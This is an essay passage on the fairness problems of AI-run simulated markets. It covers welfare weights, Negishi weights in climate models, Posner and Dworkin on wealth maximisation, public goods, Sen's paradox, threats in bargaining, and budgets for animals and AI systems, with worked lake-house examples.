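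Economists often assume that utility is the logarithm of consumption. An extra dollar then adds 1/*c* to the utility of someone who consumes *c* dollars, so that person's utility gets a weight of *c*. Someone who consumes $200,000 a year gets 100 times the weight of someone who consumes $2,000. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* describes the calculation as multiplying the effect on each person's utility by that person's wealth before adding up. If the value of an extra dollar falls faster, in proportion to 1/*c*², the richer person gets 10,000 times the weight. In each case, the weights cancel the extra good that a dollar does for the poorer person, so a dollar counts the same whoever receives it.

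*Negishi welfare weights in integrated assessment models* (Stanton, 2010) describes how Negishi also turned the result into a method for finding an equilibrium. One guesses the weights, checks how far each person's spending is from their budget, adjusts the weights and repeats. Suppose Ana has 18 tokens and Ben has 6, and the AI takes the logarithm of each person's utility, which doesn't change how they rank calendars. With equal weights, the best calendar is the familiar one, which gives Ana 9 summer and 3 winter weeks and Ben the reverse. At one token a week, each bundle costs 12 tokens. Ana has 6 left over and Ben has overspent by 6, so the AI raises her weight and lowers his. It stops when her weight is three times his, which is the ratio of their budgets.

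In Rosenfeld and Xu's formula for social welfare, a planner chooses a weight for each person, perhaps to help people on low incomes. In a simulated market, the weights follow from the starting shares instead, so a designer who starts from existing wealth also accepts a ranking of whose welfare matters most.

Defenders can reply that the weights only reflect how we choose to write the utilities. Without the logarithms, the same calendar maximises a sum in which Ana's weight is about 1.3 times Ben's instead of three times. The weights matter morally only if the utility numbers measure something that can be compared between people, and many economists doubt that any numbers do. But anyone who believes a dollar does more for a poor person than for a rich one already makes such comparisons, and so has to accept that the market total counts the poor person's welfare for less.

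### Equal budgets and the Nash product

Eisenberg and Gale's method for finding prices is a special case, in which the AI takes the logarithm of each person's utility and weights it by their budget. Only the ratio of the budgets matters, so budgets of 3 and 1 lead to the same calendar as 18 and 6. Ana gets 10.8 summer weeks and 6 winter weeks, and Ben gets 1.2 summer weeks and 6 winter weeks.

Because of the logarithms, the total depends on percentage changes in utility. Giving Ben one more of Ana's summer weeks would raise his utility by about 16% and lower hers by about 7%. An AI that weighed these percentages equally would make the change. If Ana's budget is 3 and Ben's is 1, the AI counts her loss three times, as about 21%, and leaves the week with her.

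With equal budgets, the AI maximises ln *u_A* + ln *u_B*, which is the same as maximising the product *u_A* × *u_B*. At the lake house, the market calendar gives a product of about 46.8, compared with 36 for the even split. The mathematician John Nash arrived at the same product in 1950 from a theory of bargaining. He asked for a rule that always picks an efficient deal, treats people in identical positions alike and doesn't depend on the scale of anyone's utility. It also had to pick the same deal when unchosen options are removed. The only rule that meets all four conditions maximises the product of the two people's gains over what they would get if the talks failed.

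An equal-budget market gives the same result as Nash's bargaining rule if both people would get nothing without an agreement. Suppose instead that, without one, Ana could still use the house for six weeks of each season and Ben couldn't use it at all. Nash's rule would then give Ana roughly what she could buy with 18 of the 24 tokens. Bargaining theory supports equal shares only if the parties have equally strong bargaining positions, so giving them equal budgets means choosing to treat them as if they do.

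Even then, the product is only one of several objectives that a fair-minded designer might choose. In the earlier case of the house with steps, Ana uses a wheelchair, and her satisfaction from any calendar is half her utility number. The table shows the best calendar under three objectives.

| What the AI maximises | Ana's summer and winter weeks | Ben's summer and winter weeks | Ana's satisfaction | Ben's satisfaction |
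|---|---|---|---|---|
| The sum of their satisfaction | 0 and 0 | 12 and 12 | 0 | 12 |
| The product (equal-budget market) | 9 and 3 | 3 and 9 | 3.42 | 6.84 |
| The satisfaction of whoever has less | 10.6 and 5.4 | 1.4 and 6.6 | 4.5 | 4.5 |

Maximising the sum of satisfaction gives every week to Ben, because he gets more out of each one. Maximising the product ignores Ana's disadvantage, because halving her satisfaction with every calendar halves every product and doesn't change which is largest. A designer may have good reasons to choose the equal-budget market's calendar over the other two, but because all three are efficient, those reasons have to come from a theory of fairness.

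### A precedent in climate economics

Climate economists have had to choose such weights for the whole world. They work out how far to cut emissions using integrated assessment models, which combine the economy and the climate. Many of these models divide the world into regions and compute the plan with the highest total utility.

Even before climate change is considered, maximising total welfare requires moving income between regions until everyone has the same, because an extra dollar does more for a poor region than for a rich one. Modellers considered this unrealistic, and Stanton quotes one team's fear that climate change would be "drowned by the vastly larger problem of underdevelopment". They avoided the problem by using Negishi weights. Modellers first run the model with no trade or transfers between regions and calculate each region's marginal utility of consumption in each period.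 They then run it again, using the inverse of each marginal utility as a weight. A dollar now counts the same everywhere, so moving income no longer raises the total.

*Optimal Carbon Prices in an Unequal World* (Lang, 2025) gives a further reason for using Negishi weights. They lead to a single carbon price for all regions, so emissions fall wherever it costs least to reduce them. According to Lang, several well-known models use these weights, including RICE, MERGE, REMIND and WITCH.

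Stanton objects that these models treat human welfare as more valuable in richer regions, and that they adjust for wealth inconsistently. They assume that future people will be richer and count a dollar of damage to them for less, but they make no such adjustment between rich and poor regions today. If consumption per person grows by 2% a year, people in 50 years will consume about 2.7 times as much as people today. With logarithmic utility, a dollar of damage to them counts for about 37 cents, even if the modeller gives no preference to the present for its own sake. But a dollar of damage today counts the same in two regions even if one is 2.7 times as rich as the other.

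She also objects to how modellers present the weights. Technical descriptions usually say that the weights equalise the "shadow price of capital", so politicians who read that a policy is optimal are unlikely to know that the model has ruled out redistribution. She suggests that modellers could keep the weights but explain them, drop them and let the model redistribute income, maximise money openly, or use models that don't maximise welfare.

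The usual defence is that the weights are a device for predicting what competitive markets would do. Lang quotes one modeller's view that, if the distribution of endowments is ethically unacceptable, the maximisation is "purely algorithmic" and has no compelling moral force. This is a reasonable defence of a forecast, but an AI that carries out the result also has to justify the allocation.

Equal weights can change climate policy a lot, even without transfers. Suppose people in a rich region consume four times as much as people in a poor one, and utility is logarithmic. One more tonne of carbon dioxide does $10 of damage in the rich region and $30 in the poor one, however much the regions cut emissions. With Negishi weights, the AI adds the two damages and sets a carbon price of $40 in both regions.

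With equal weights, a dollar lost in the poor region counts as much as four dollars lost in the rich one. The damage from each tonne is then 10 + 4 × 30 = $130 in the rich region's dollars, so the rich region should keep cutting until the last tonne costs $130 to avoid. The same damage is $32.50 in the poor region's dollars, so the poor region should cut only until the last tonne costs that much. If the price has to be the same everywhere and both regions respond to it equally, the best price is $52.

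Equal weights can also make policy less strict. If the tonne did $30 of damage in the rich region and $10 in the poor one, the best common price would be $28 under equal weights, compared with $40 under Negishi weights. Lang proves that, for two regions, the common price should be higher under equal weights when the ratio of the poor region's benefits to the rich region's is greater than the same ratio for costs.

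Lang then runs both sets of weights through RICE. The best common carbon price for 2025 is about 15% higher with equal weights than with Negishi weights. If prices can differ between regions, rich regions pay more, poor regions pay less, and total emissions are 21% lower than with Negishi weights. Africa influences the common price most because it has the highest marginal damages and the fastest-growing population. The best common price for Africa is more than twice the best one for the United States.

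Other modellers have moved away from Negishi weights. Budolfson and Dennig calculate regional carbon prices with NICE, a version of RICE that adds inequality within countries, and compare them with the Negishi-weighted result. Stanton mentions versions of two other models, FUND and PAGE, that give more weight to losses in poor regions.

Lang recommends deciding how much people count separately from deciding what is feasible. If rich countries won't make large transfers, the modeller should enter that as a limit on the available policies and leave the weights equal. Negishi weights combine the two, so a political obstacle looks like a judgement about whose welfare matters. Similarly, an AI that can't change Ana's and Ben's wealth can accept that limit and still count them equally when it decides who gets August.

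### Giving each thing to the highest bidder

If a dollar counts the same for everyone, an AI might skip the prices and give each thing to whoever would pay most for it. McAllester's goal of maximising consumption weighted by price is closely related. Economists usually justify such rules with a test that Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed in 1939 and 1940. A change passes if the people who gain could compensate the people who lose and still come out ahead, whether or not they pay.

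The economist Amartya Sen concluded that compensation tests are "either redundant or unconvincing", as quoted by Stanton. If the winners compensate the losers, everyone is at least as well off as before, and nobody needs a special test to approve of the change. If they don't, it is little comfort to the losers that they could have.

In 1941 Tibor Scitovsky found that the test can also give contradictory results. Suppose Ana and Ben have two summer weeks and two winter weeks left to allocate, but repairs will close the house for one of the four. If the repairs take place in winter, Ana gets two summer weeks and Ben gets one winter week. If they take place in summer, Ana gets one summer week and Ben gets two winter weeks. Both would most like one week in each season.

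If the repairs move from winter to summer, Ben gains a winter week that he could give to Ana. She would then have a week in each season, which she prefers to her two summer weeks, and Ben would be no worse off than before, so the change passes the test. Moving the repairs back to winter also passes. Ana gains a summer week that she could give to Ben, who prefers a week in each season to his two winter weeks, and she would be no worse off. An AI that followed the test without requiring anyone to hand over the week they gained could keep moving the repairs back and forth forever.

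Measuring everything in money puts all outcomes on one scale, which Lawyers Week's *A Modest Critique of Posner's Wealth Maximization Normative Theory* suggests solves the problem, but the amounts can depend on who owns what. In the speedboat dispute, Ben would have paid less for a quiet August than Ana's price for the boat. If he already had a right to the quiet, he would have demanded more than her price to give it up.

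Dworkin's 1980 essay "Is Wealth a Value?" (published in Spanish as *¿Es la riqueza un valor?*, 1998) addresses this problem by counting a transfer as an increase in wealth only if the new owner values the thing more by both the buying price and the selling price. Under this rule, the speedboat dispute has no answer. Glick and Lozada argue that most scholars who apply economics to law claim to follow Kaldor and Hicks but really add up consumer surplus, the gap between what people would pay and what they do pay. Glick and Lozada consider this even less defensible.

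### Posner and Dworkin on wealth as a value

The best-known defender of awarding things to the highest bidder is the judge and legal scholar Richard Posner. He argued that judges should maximise wealth, by which he meant the total value of everything in society, measured by what each thing's owner would pay for it. He thought the law should let people bargain where they can do so easily, and that judges should otherwise "mimic" the market by imposing the result it would have reached.

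Dworkin illustrates the rule with a confectioner whose noisy machine disturbs the doctor next door. Stopping the machine would cost the confectioner $10, and running it costs the doctor $9. If bargaining would cost more than a dollar, a judge who maximises wealth lets the machine run, and the doctor gets nothing. But if the doctor had owned the right to quiet and bargaining had been free, the confectioner would have had to pay the doctor more than $9 to run the machine. The judge's ruling leaves the machine running, as a market would, but without that payment.

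Posner knew that maximising wealth does not always maximise happiness. In *The Economics of Justice* (1981), he imagines two families who want a scarce growth hormone. The poor family's child will be a dwarf without it. The rich family wants to make a child of normal height a few inches taller, and can pay more. Posner accepts that the hormone would bring more happiness to the poor family, but says that it is more valuable to the rich one, because by value he means willingness to pay.

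Suppose the rich family has $1,000,000 and would pay $10,000, while the poor family has $20,000 and would pay $7,000. The rich family is offering 1% of what it has and the poor family 35%. With logarithmic utility, the hormone is worth about 43 times as much to the poor family. But Negishi's weights count the rich family's utility 50 times as much, so the hormone goes to its tall child.

Posner thought that a system based on wealth was still morally better than one based on happiness. To have money to spend, people usually have to produce something others want, whereas a desire by itself does nothing for anyone else. He also made a separate claim about authority, that people would consent to such a system. The argument from production has some force when two adults bid with money they have earned. It has little force here, because neither child has produced anything and the rich family may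 have inherited its money.

Dworkin replies with an example. Derek owns a book that he would sell for $2, and Amartya would pay $3 for it. A tyrant takes the book from Derek and gives it to Amartya without payment. Social wealth has risen by a dollar. Dworkin asks whether the new situation is better in any way, setting aside whether the gain is worth the injustice, and he thinks most people would say no.

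Defenders of wealth maximisation can reply that a sensible legal system would forbid such seizures, because secure property makes a society richer in the long run. Dworkin calls this evasive, because it doesn't address whether this particular transfer achieved anything. A utilitarian can at least say that if Amartya will enjoy the book more than Derek did, the transfer increased happiness, even if it would be unwise to let tyrants pursue happiness this way.

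Dworkin then rules out that answer too. Derek is poor and ill, the book is one of his few comforts, and he would sell it only because he needs medicine. Amartya is rich and contented, and would pay $3 for the slim chance that he will read it one day. The transfer now makes people much less happy overall but still raises wealth by a dollar. In Dworkin's view, it is morally no better for the book to belong to the person who would pay more for it than to the person whose name comes first in the alphabet.

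A complete simulated market would treat Derek better than the tyrant does, because it would charge Amartya between $2 and $3 and give the money to Derek, who could then buy medicine. But maximising social wealth, as Posner wanted, gives no reason to pay Derek. Moving $2.50 from Amartya to Derek leaves social wealth unchanged, or reduces it if the payment costs anything to arrange. A designer who tells an AI to give things to whoever would pay most for them has given it the tyrant's rule, and would need to add a separate instruction to make the payments.

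### Many small disputes, followed by transfers

Dworkin's story shows at most that wealth isn't valuable in itself. He recognises that it could still be worth pursuing for its effects, for example because a richer society has more to spend on reducing poverty. The case for the highest-bidder rule is stronger if an AI applies it to thousands of small disputes and the government redistributes through taxes. People who lose one dispute win another, total wealth grows, and the government can support anyone who falls behind. In 1994 the legal economists Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell argued that governments should redistribute through taxes and not through legal rules, because redistributive rules discourage work just as taxes do and also lead people to use resources less efficiently.

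One can test this with a hundred small disputes between Ana and Ben, where each person's stake in each dispute is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10 points of satisfaction. With equal wealth, both would pay a dollar per point, so the higher bidder would always be the person who cares more. Each could expect about 333 points in total, a third more than the 250 they could expect if a coin decided every dispute.

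Now suppose Ana is richer and would pay three dollars per point, while Ben would still pay one. The table shows, in dollars, what each person can expect from the hundred disputes. The sums are too small to change how much either of them values a dollar.

| Rule | Worth to Ana | Worth to Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Toss a coin | $750 | $250 |
| Favour the higher bidder, without payment | $1,444 | $111 |
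| Count each dollar of Ben's bids as three | $1,000 | $333 |
| Favour the higher bidder, then move $300 from Ana to Ben | $1,144 | $411 |

Ben wins only one dispute in six under the highest-bidder rule. More disputes would even out luck, but they won't help Ben because Ana has the same advantage in every one. If no transfer follows, Ben would do better with a coin toss, which would let him win about half the disputes.

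The last two rows support Kaplow and Shavell. Tilting the rule in Ben's favour gives him $333, but keeping the highest-bidder rule and transferring $300 from Ana to Ben leaves both of them better off, because that rule creates $1,555 of value and the tilted rule only $1,333. This advantage depends on somebody making the transfer. An AI that settles disputes but can't tax Ana, or expect anyone else to, has to choose among the first three rows, and Ben has good reason to prefer the third. Lang similarly argues that equal carbon prices are best for everyone's welfare if countries can also share income freely, but that unequal prices can be better if they can't.

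Governments often face the same choice. Liscow, a law professor, imagines a city that can build neighbourhood parks for $1 million each. The residents of a rich neighbourhood would pay $2 million for one, and the residents of a poor neighbourhood only $500,000. If the city goes by willingness to pay, it builds only in the rich neighbourhood. If the two neighbourhoods split the cost, the rich one gains $1.5 million and the poor one loses $500,000. The city could then transfer $1 million from the rich neighbourhood to the poor one, which would leave each $500,000 better off. If it doesn't, and makes the same decision about libraries and street lights, the poor neighbourhood keeps paying for things it doesn't get.

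An AI could make these transfers more easily than a government can, since it would already have calculated who gained and by how much. At the lake house, it could return some tokens to Ben after every dispute. But the argument for averaging over many cases works only if the individual losses are small. The family that needs the growth hormone will bid for it once, and no amount of money paid after the child has stopped growing can replace the treatment.

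## What prices leave out: shared goods, rights, threats and those who cannot pay

Prices suit goods that only one person can use, such as the growth hormone or a given week at the lake house, because each person can buy a different amount at the same price. They work less well for things that everybody gets at once, or things that nobody should be able to buy.

### Goods that everyone shares

Suppose weeds are spreading through the lake, and a diver will clear them for $20 an hour. Clear water is a public good because it benefits both Ana and Ben, whoever pays. The clearing is initially worth $30 an hour to Ana and $20 an hour to Ben, and its value to each falls by $2 with every hour of work. If they decide separately, Ana hires the diver for five hours and stops, since more clearing would be worth less to her than it costs. Ben gets the benefit of those five hours for free, and more clearing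 would be worth only $10 an hour to him, so he doesn't hire the diver.

This is inefficient, because another hour would be worth almost $30 to the two of them together and would cost $20. They should continue until the total reaches 7.5 hours. In 1919 the Swedish economist Erik Lindahl described prices that would lead them there. Everybody gets the same amount of a public good, but each person pays a different price. If Ana pays $15 an hour and Ben pays $5, each wants 7.5 hours. Perrier allows for such personalised prices when extending the first welfare theorem to economies with advanced AI.

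Ben may still object, because he gained $75 when Ana paid for everything and gains only about $56 after paying his share. The AI also has to know what clear water is worth to him, and he has a reason to understate it.

Goldstein and Salib describe externalities as bargaining failures, and argue that if bargaining were easy enough, everyone who breathes the air would negotiate the best level of pollution with the polluters. This is plausible for two owners, since Ana can refuse to hire the diver until Ben pays. But if a million people swim in the lake, each can refuse to pay and still swim, however easy it is to negotiate. For public goods, Goldstein and Salib rely on democracy. A leader who needs majority support finds it cheaper to build one road that everyone uses than to buy off millions of voters individually.

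### A kingdom in which nobody gives

People can also share a good that they never use. In *Moral public goods*, Christiano imagines a kingdom with a million peasants and a thousand nobles, where each noble earns as much as 10,000 peasants. Each noble cares as much about themselves as about all the peasants combined, and everyone's welfare is the logarithm of their income.

If a peasant earns 1 and a noble earns 10,000, the noble loses 1/10,000 in welfare by giving away one unit of income. The peasant who receives it gains about 1, but the noble values a peasant's welfare only a millionth as much as their own. By the noble's own standards, keeping the money is a hundred times better than giving it.

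Now suppose a tax takes one unit from every noble. Each noble still loses 1/10,000, but the peasants receive 1,000 units, which is worth 1/1,000 to each noble, or ten times the loss.

One can also work out how high a tax they would accept. If the tax takes a fraction *t* of the nobles' income and divides it among the peasants, each noble wants to maximise

ln(10,000(1 − *t*)) + ln(1 + 10*t*).

The nobles do best at a tax rate of 45%, where the two groups have the same total income. They prefer any rate below 90% to no tax, and break even at 90%. Christiano concludes that the argument supports redistributing around half of income, but not making incomes almost equal.

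A market simulation that included only what each person buys for themselves would leave the kingdom as it is, even though every noble and every peasant would prefer the tax. This is consistent with the first welfare theorem because the theorem assumes that people care only about their own goods.

Christiano's example works for nobles with a wide range of generosity, although one commenter objected that he had chosen nobles just generous enough to support a tax and not quite generous enough to give. The nobles would support some tax if they cared about all the peasants together a tenth as much as about themselves. They would give alone only if they cared about the peasants more than a hundred times as much as about themselves. The second threshold is a thousand times the first because there are a thousand nobles, and the gap would be larger in a country with millions of taxpayers.

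Christiano uses the example against the libertarian David Friedman, who wrote that if almost everyone wants to feed the hungry, someone kind will do it without the state. In the kingdom, nobody feeds the hungry even though everyone wants them fed. A noble who doesn't care about the peasants would lose from the tax, but Christiano accepts this because a government can't just ask people whether they would like to pay.

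### Contracts and taxes

Davidson, MacAskill and Taylor, in *Moral public goods are a big deal for whether we get a good future* (2026), trace the argument to Milton Friedman, David's father, and apply it to a much richer society. In their main example, ten billion people have $100 trillion between them to spend on three things. The first is basic goods, which matter less to each person the more they have. The second is private projects, such as simulations of themselves, which nobody else values. The third is a shared aim, such as new civilisations full of flourishing people, which everyone values a little. Each person values a dollar spent on their private project five billion times as much as a dollar spent on the shared aim.

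| Who decides | Basic goods | Private projects | Shared aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ruler | $400 | Almost $100 trillion | Nothing |
| Ten billion people separately | $4 trillion | $96 trillion | Nothing |
| Ten billion people together | $1 trillion | Nothing | $99 trillion |

When people act together, each person who gives up a dollar gets $10 billion spent on the shared aim. That is worth it even to someone who values a dollar for themselves five billion times as much as a dollar spent on that aim. Davidson and colleagues therefore favour spreading power widely, while keeping governments that can tax people for the goods they vote for.

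They had hoped that superintelligent AI would make taxes unnecessary by arranging voluntary contracts, but they now doubt it. In an assurance contract, people promise to pay only if enough others do. If everyone has to sign, one stubborn or irrational person can block the deal. If 90% is enough, each person can hope to be in the other 10%, and in a large population one signature almost never determines whether the contract takes effect. Better technology might also add a new way to avoid paying. People could alter themselves so that they no longer cared about the shared aim, and whoever designed the contract would then have no reason to include them.

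A simulated market doesn't need people's signatures, because the AI can charge everyone their Lindahl price without asking. The AI is then in effect a tax authority, and it needs whatever justification taxes need. The problem of self-alteration remains, because charging people according to how much they care gives them a reason to make themselves care less.

The case for spreading power also depends on people's preferences. Some people may give a fixed fraction of their income to good causes, however much good each dollar does, so coordination would not change how much they give. Davidson and colleagues think that much present behaviour fits this description. Others may want a certain amount for themselves before they care about anything else. If power is spread among ten billion such people, each of them will want that amount, whereas a single ruler would take it only once, so spreading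 resources could leave less for the shared aim.

### Charging for tolerance

Davidson and colleagues also worry that people might coordinate to do something bad, such as punishing wrongdoers too harshly. The same problem arises at the lake house if the AI puts a price on everyone's concern for others.

Suppose Ana holds a prayer meeting on the dock every July, when Ben is in the city. He never sees or hears it, but he despises her religion and would need $150 to accept the meeting, which is worth $100 to Ana. If the AI treats the meeting like damage to a boat, it charges her $150 to compensate him, and she gives the meeting up. Giving Ana the right to pray protects her from the charge, but that protection comes from the right and not from the price.

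An AI could leave some preferences out of the calculation. In the 1970s Dworkin argued that preferences about what other people should have or do can corrupt a utilitarian total, because they let some people's contempt reduce what others get. Harsanyi wanted to exclude only antisocial preferences, such as malice and sadism. *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare* (Chang, 2000) considers how such exclusions might reconcile social welfare with liberal rights.

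Either exclusion creates a problem. If the AI ignores all preferences about other people, it ignores the nobles' concern for the peasants too, and can no longer argue that everyone would support the tax. If it ignores only hostile preferences, it has to decide which ones are hostile. Ben may say, sincerely, that he is worried about Ana's soul. To decide whether his worry should count, the AI needs a view about which concerns for other people are legitimate, and many people hoped a market would make such views unnecessary.

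### Sen's paradox

Efficiency and personal rights can conflict even when no money is involved. *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (Sen, 1970) starts from the idea that some choices are a person's own business, whatever the majority prefers. Its examples are the colour of their walls and whether they sleep on their back or their belly.

In the best-known case, which Crooked Timber's *Lewd and Prude* (2009) retells, two people called Prude and Lewd have one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. Prude would most like nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than let Lewd read it. Lewd would most like Prude to read it, but would rather read it himself than have nobody read it.

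| | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prude | Nobody reads it | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it |
| Lewd | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it | Nobody reads it |

If Lewd and Prude may each decide whether to read the book, then Lewd reading it has to rank above nobody reading it, because Lewd wants to read it. Nobody reading it has to rank above Prude reading it, because Prude doesn't want to. But both of them prefer Prude reading it to Lewd reading it, so efficiency requires ranking the first above the second. These three rankings form a cycle, so every outcome has another ranked above it.

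Sen proved that no rule can always respect both unanimous preferences and even this very small set of rights. The conflict arises only when people care about one another's private choices. Later work hasn't removed it. Mapping Ignorance reports that the philosopher Hun Chung found the conflict can still occur when people may describe and understand the same events differently.

The usual reply is that rights include the right to make a deal. Prude could promise to read the book if Lewd promises not to, and if both sign freely, nobody has violated anyone's rights. But Prude would have little reason to keep his word. Once Lewd has given up the book, Prude would rather not read it either, so somebody would have to check that he did. Even if one accepts such contracts, they don't justify what a simulated market does, because the AI gives Prude the novel on a prediction that he would have made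 the deal, without his having signed anything.

A more promising approach, in the spirit of John Stuart Mill, is to consider efficiency when choosing a general code of rights and then let people do as they like within it. At the lake house, this would mean settling in advance that prayer and reading are up to each owner. The AI would then compute prices for the weeks but not for Ana's meeting, even in the unusual case where both owners would gain from a trade.

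### What should not be for sale

Many philosophers would exclude more than prayer from the market. The literature includes Michael Walzer's *Spheres of Justice* (1983), Anderson's *Value in Ethics and Economics* (1993), and books by Debra Satz (2010) and Michael Sandel. It contains two main arguments, which a designer has to answer differently.

First, sellers may be under unfair pressure. Someone who sells a kidney to feed their children has agreed to the sale, but only because the alternative was worse. *Satz' Account of Noxious Markets* (2013) explains that Satz gives great weight to the vulnerability of very poor people and doesn't think consent makes a sale acceptable. Her account also applies to markets that economists would call perfect, since an efficient sale can still exploit someone or damage their standing as an equal.

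Defenders of markets reply that banning kidney sales takes away a poor person's best option and leaves them just as poor. This is a serious objection to a government that does nothing beyond the ban. An AI that assigns starting shares could do more by giving everyone enough to live on before anyone trades. If few people then offered their kidneys, that would suggest poverty had been causing the sales. But the AI should never take a poor man's kidney because it computed that he would have sold it, since even a real market lets him refuse.

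The second argument is that selling some things corrupts them. Suppose Ben insulted Ana's family, she wants an apology, and the AI finds that he would apologise for two tokens. Ana can afford it, but a purchased apology isn't what she wanted. Equal budgets don't help, because the problem isn't caused by anyone's poverty. Anderson holds more generally that people value things in different ways, such as with love, respect or admiration, and that market norms suit only some of these ways.

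Satz herself thinks this argument has limited reach. Replying to Sandel in Boston Review's *The Egalitarian Intuition*, she accepts that markets shape culture and relationships. But apart from a few cases like friendship, where a sale destroys the thing sold, she sees no close link between how people value a good and whether they sell it. People can regard food as a basic human need and still not object to selling spaghetti. Jason Brennan and Peter Jaworski go further in *Markets Without Limits* (2016), arguing that if you may give something away, you may sell it. Storr and Choi, in *Do Markets Corrupt Our Morals?*, argue that markets support virtue and make people more sociable. If they are right, that is a reason to keep real trade, because Ana and Ben don't learn honesty or tact from deals an AI computes for them.

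The second argument still partly applies to a simulated market, even though nobody buys or sells anything. *Moral Limits of What Exactly* helps to show why by distinguishing several things that people may object to, including treating a good as a commodity and exchanging it on a market. An AI that allocated votes by willingness to pay would treat votes as a commodity even without holding an auction.

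Walzer thinks success in one part of life should not bring advantages in all the others. In his view, each kind of good has its own principle of distribution, so medical care should follow need and public honours should follow merit. Designers could respect this by using separate currencies for different kinds of goods. Wharton's students, for example, can spend their artificial money only on courses. But separate currencies prevent people from trading one kind of good for another. When Ana and Ben had one budget for the house and the car, she could give up time with the car for weeks at the lake, which separate budgets would rule out.

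### Rights that goods cannot replace

Perrier formalizes a related idea in a paper on the second welfare theorem. Each person has a bundle of goods *x* and a set of autonomy rights *a*, which might include control over one's body or over changes to one's own mind. A right is non-fungible if no change in the person's goods could exactly compensate for a change in that right, leaving the person indifferent between the old situation and the new one.

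Suppose Ana has a right to be free of cameras in her bedroom, and no number of summer weeks would make up for losing it. According to the second welfare theorem, the AI can reach any efficient outcome by choosing the right starting shares and letting people trade. That fails if the outcome includes Ana's privacy and no rule protects it. More tokens would let her buy more weeks but not privacy, so somebody has to protect the right directly. Perrier makes such protection one of seven conditions that the standard proof needs in an economy with superintelligent AI.

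Perrier makes clear that the result has a narrow scope. The seven conditions are necessary for the usual proof, which finds prices by drawing a flat boundary between what is feasible and what people would prefer. Other ways of supporting an outcome might exist, and meeting all seven conditions doesn't guarantee success.

The definition is also hard to meet. Many people say their privacy is priceless but give it up for a free app, so they don't hold a non-fungible right in this sense. Ana may also refuse to name a price because she hopes for a better offer. An AI can't easily tell this from a refusal to sell at any price, and offering her larger sums to find out would pressure her to give up the right. It is safer to decide which rights to protect before trading begins. But politics then has to decide what can be traded, instead of only choosing the starting shares and leaving the rest to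 the market.

### Threats

In a price-based simulation, Ana can only choose among bundles she can afford, whereas in a bargain she can also make threats. Suppose someone offers her and Ben $100 to rent the house for a weekend, and both must agree or neither gets anything. Nash's rule, which maximises the product of their gains, gives them $50 each, assuming each values every dollar equally.

Now suppose Ana says that if the talks fail, she will spend $10 on sinking Ben's boat, which is worth $60. If Ben believes her, failure would cost her $10 and him $60. The rule now maximises (*A* + 10)(*B* + 60), where *A* and *B* are their shares of the $100, and it gives Ana $75 and Ben $25. Ana doesn't sink the boat, but the AI has rewarded her for being able to do $60 of harm for $10.

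Moorhouse and MacAskill see threats as a major danger to the trade they hope for between moral outlooks. In their example, Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't. Alice can threaten to mistreat many animals unless Bob gives her resources for purposes he finds worthless. Whether he gives in or refuses, he will probably think the world is worse than if Alice had never existed.

They add that carrying out a few threats could destroy much of the future's value, because many moral views give bad things more weight than good things of the same size. People with good values may also be less willing to make threats, and so lose resources to those who make them. An AI that simulates the bargain can compute the result without anyone carrying out a threat. But if the simulated bargain rewards the ability to do harm, people will invest in that ability, and some of the harm may happen outside the simulation.

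The remedy is to change the baseline, the outcome from which the AI measures each person's gains. Based on Moorhouse and MacAskill's comparison, the AI could ask how Bob would have fared if Alice had never existed. This test identifies extortion in their example, but it is too strict for people who share things. Ana and Ben would each have the whole lake house if the other had never existed, but no calendar can give both of them that much time there.

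Another baseline is what each person would do if their actions could not influence the other's choices. Ana wouldn't pay $10 to sink a boat if it gained her nothing, so the baseline returns to zero for both and each gets $50. Alice wouldn't mistreat animals either, because she has no interest in doing so for its own sake. This test also separates threats from ordinary conflicts. If Ana would run her speedboat in August anyway because she enjoys it, Ben's payment for quiet isn't extortion.

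If an AI excludes only harm that people would do to gain leverage, someone could get around the test by learning to enjoy sinking boats, or by altering an AI delegate so that it did. A baseline in which everyone respects everyone else's rights deals with this, because Ana has no right to sink Ben's boat even if she would enjoy it. But that baseline doesn't exclude harms that the law allows, which may include Alice's harm to the animals if she owns them. An AI would do best to use both tests. It would then depend on a prior account of rights, and Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that all parties would accept a legal system that reliably prevented threats, since people who are good at making threats would have something to lose.

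### Parties without a budget

Bob's animals can't bargain for themselves and have no money. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that people slaughter about 200 million chickens a day, and that chickens can't win better treatment by protesting, striking and organising, as many groups have. An animal's suffering counts in a market only as far as somebody with money cares about it.

An AI could give animals a budget and appoint a trustee to spend it. Suppose a pair of loons nests on the lake and needs summer weeks when nobody uses the house. Ana and Ben each have 12 tokens and their usual tastes, and the trustee spends all the loons' tokens on empty summer weeks.

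| Tokens for the loons | Empty summer weeks | Ana's summer weeks | Ben's summer weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 9 | 3 |
| 4 | 3 | 6.75 | 2.25 |
| 12 | 6 | 4.5 | 1.5 |

All three calendars are Pareto efficient, even if the loons count as parties, because each extra week the loons get comes from Ana or Ben. Equal budgets don't settle which calendar to choose either. They seemed fair for Ana and Ben because both have equal claims as owners, but nobody has shown that a loon has the same claim, or whether a pair of loons should count as one party or two.

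In the paper on the first welfare theorem, Perrier makes this choice explicit. Before any trade, somebody has to sort every non-human party into one of four classes: tools, delegates that act for someone else, agents that count because they direct their own economic lives, and welfare subjects that count because, for instance, they can feel. Humans always count. An outcome that is efficient under one classification may be inefficient under another. If Ana has no preference between two moorings for her boat, and one would crush the loons' nest, both are efficient when only the owners count, but only the one that spares the nest is efficient when the loons count too.

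Future people pose another problem, because today's decisions affect how many of them there will be. A trustee with 12 tokens for each future person can't know its total budget until the AI has made choices that the budget was supposed to influence. Goldstein and Salib hope that longer lives will help, since investors who expect to live for thousands of years will want the distant future to be pleasant. They concede that these investors would mostly prefer assets that benefit only themselves, but might also fund research that everyone can use. These investments would not give future people a claim of their own.

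Goldstein and Salib propose legal rights and duties for AI systems that have their own goals, which would let the systems own property and make contracts. They think giving AI systems votes is more dangerous, because anyone with enough computing power could create millions of loyal voters. Giving AI systems equal budgets has the same flaw. If each system received 12 tokens, Ana could run a hundred copies of one that wanted her to be at the lake in July, and together they would have 1,200 tokens to spend on getting her there.

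A budget may also fail to protect the system that receives it. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine digital minds designed to enjoy servitude and never complain, and they think this servitude might still be wrong. If such a mind received 12 tokens, it would probably spend them on its owner's comfort.

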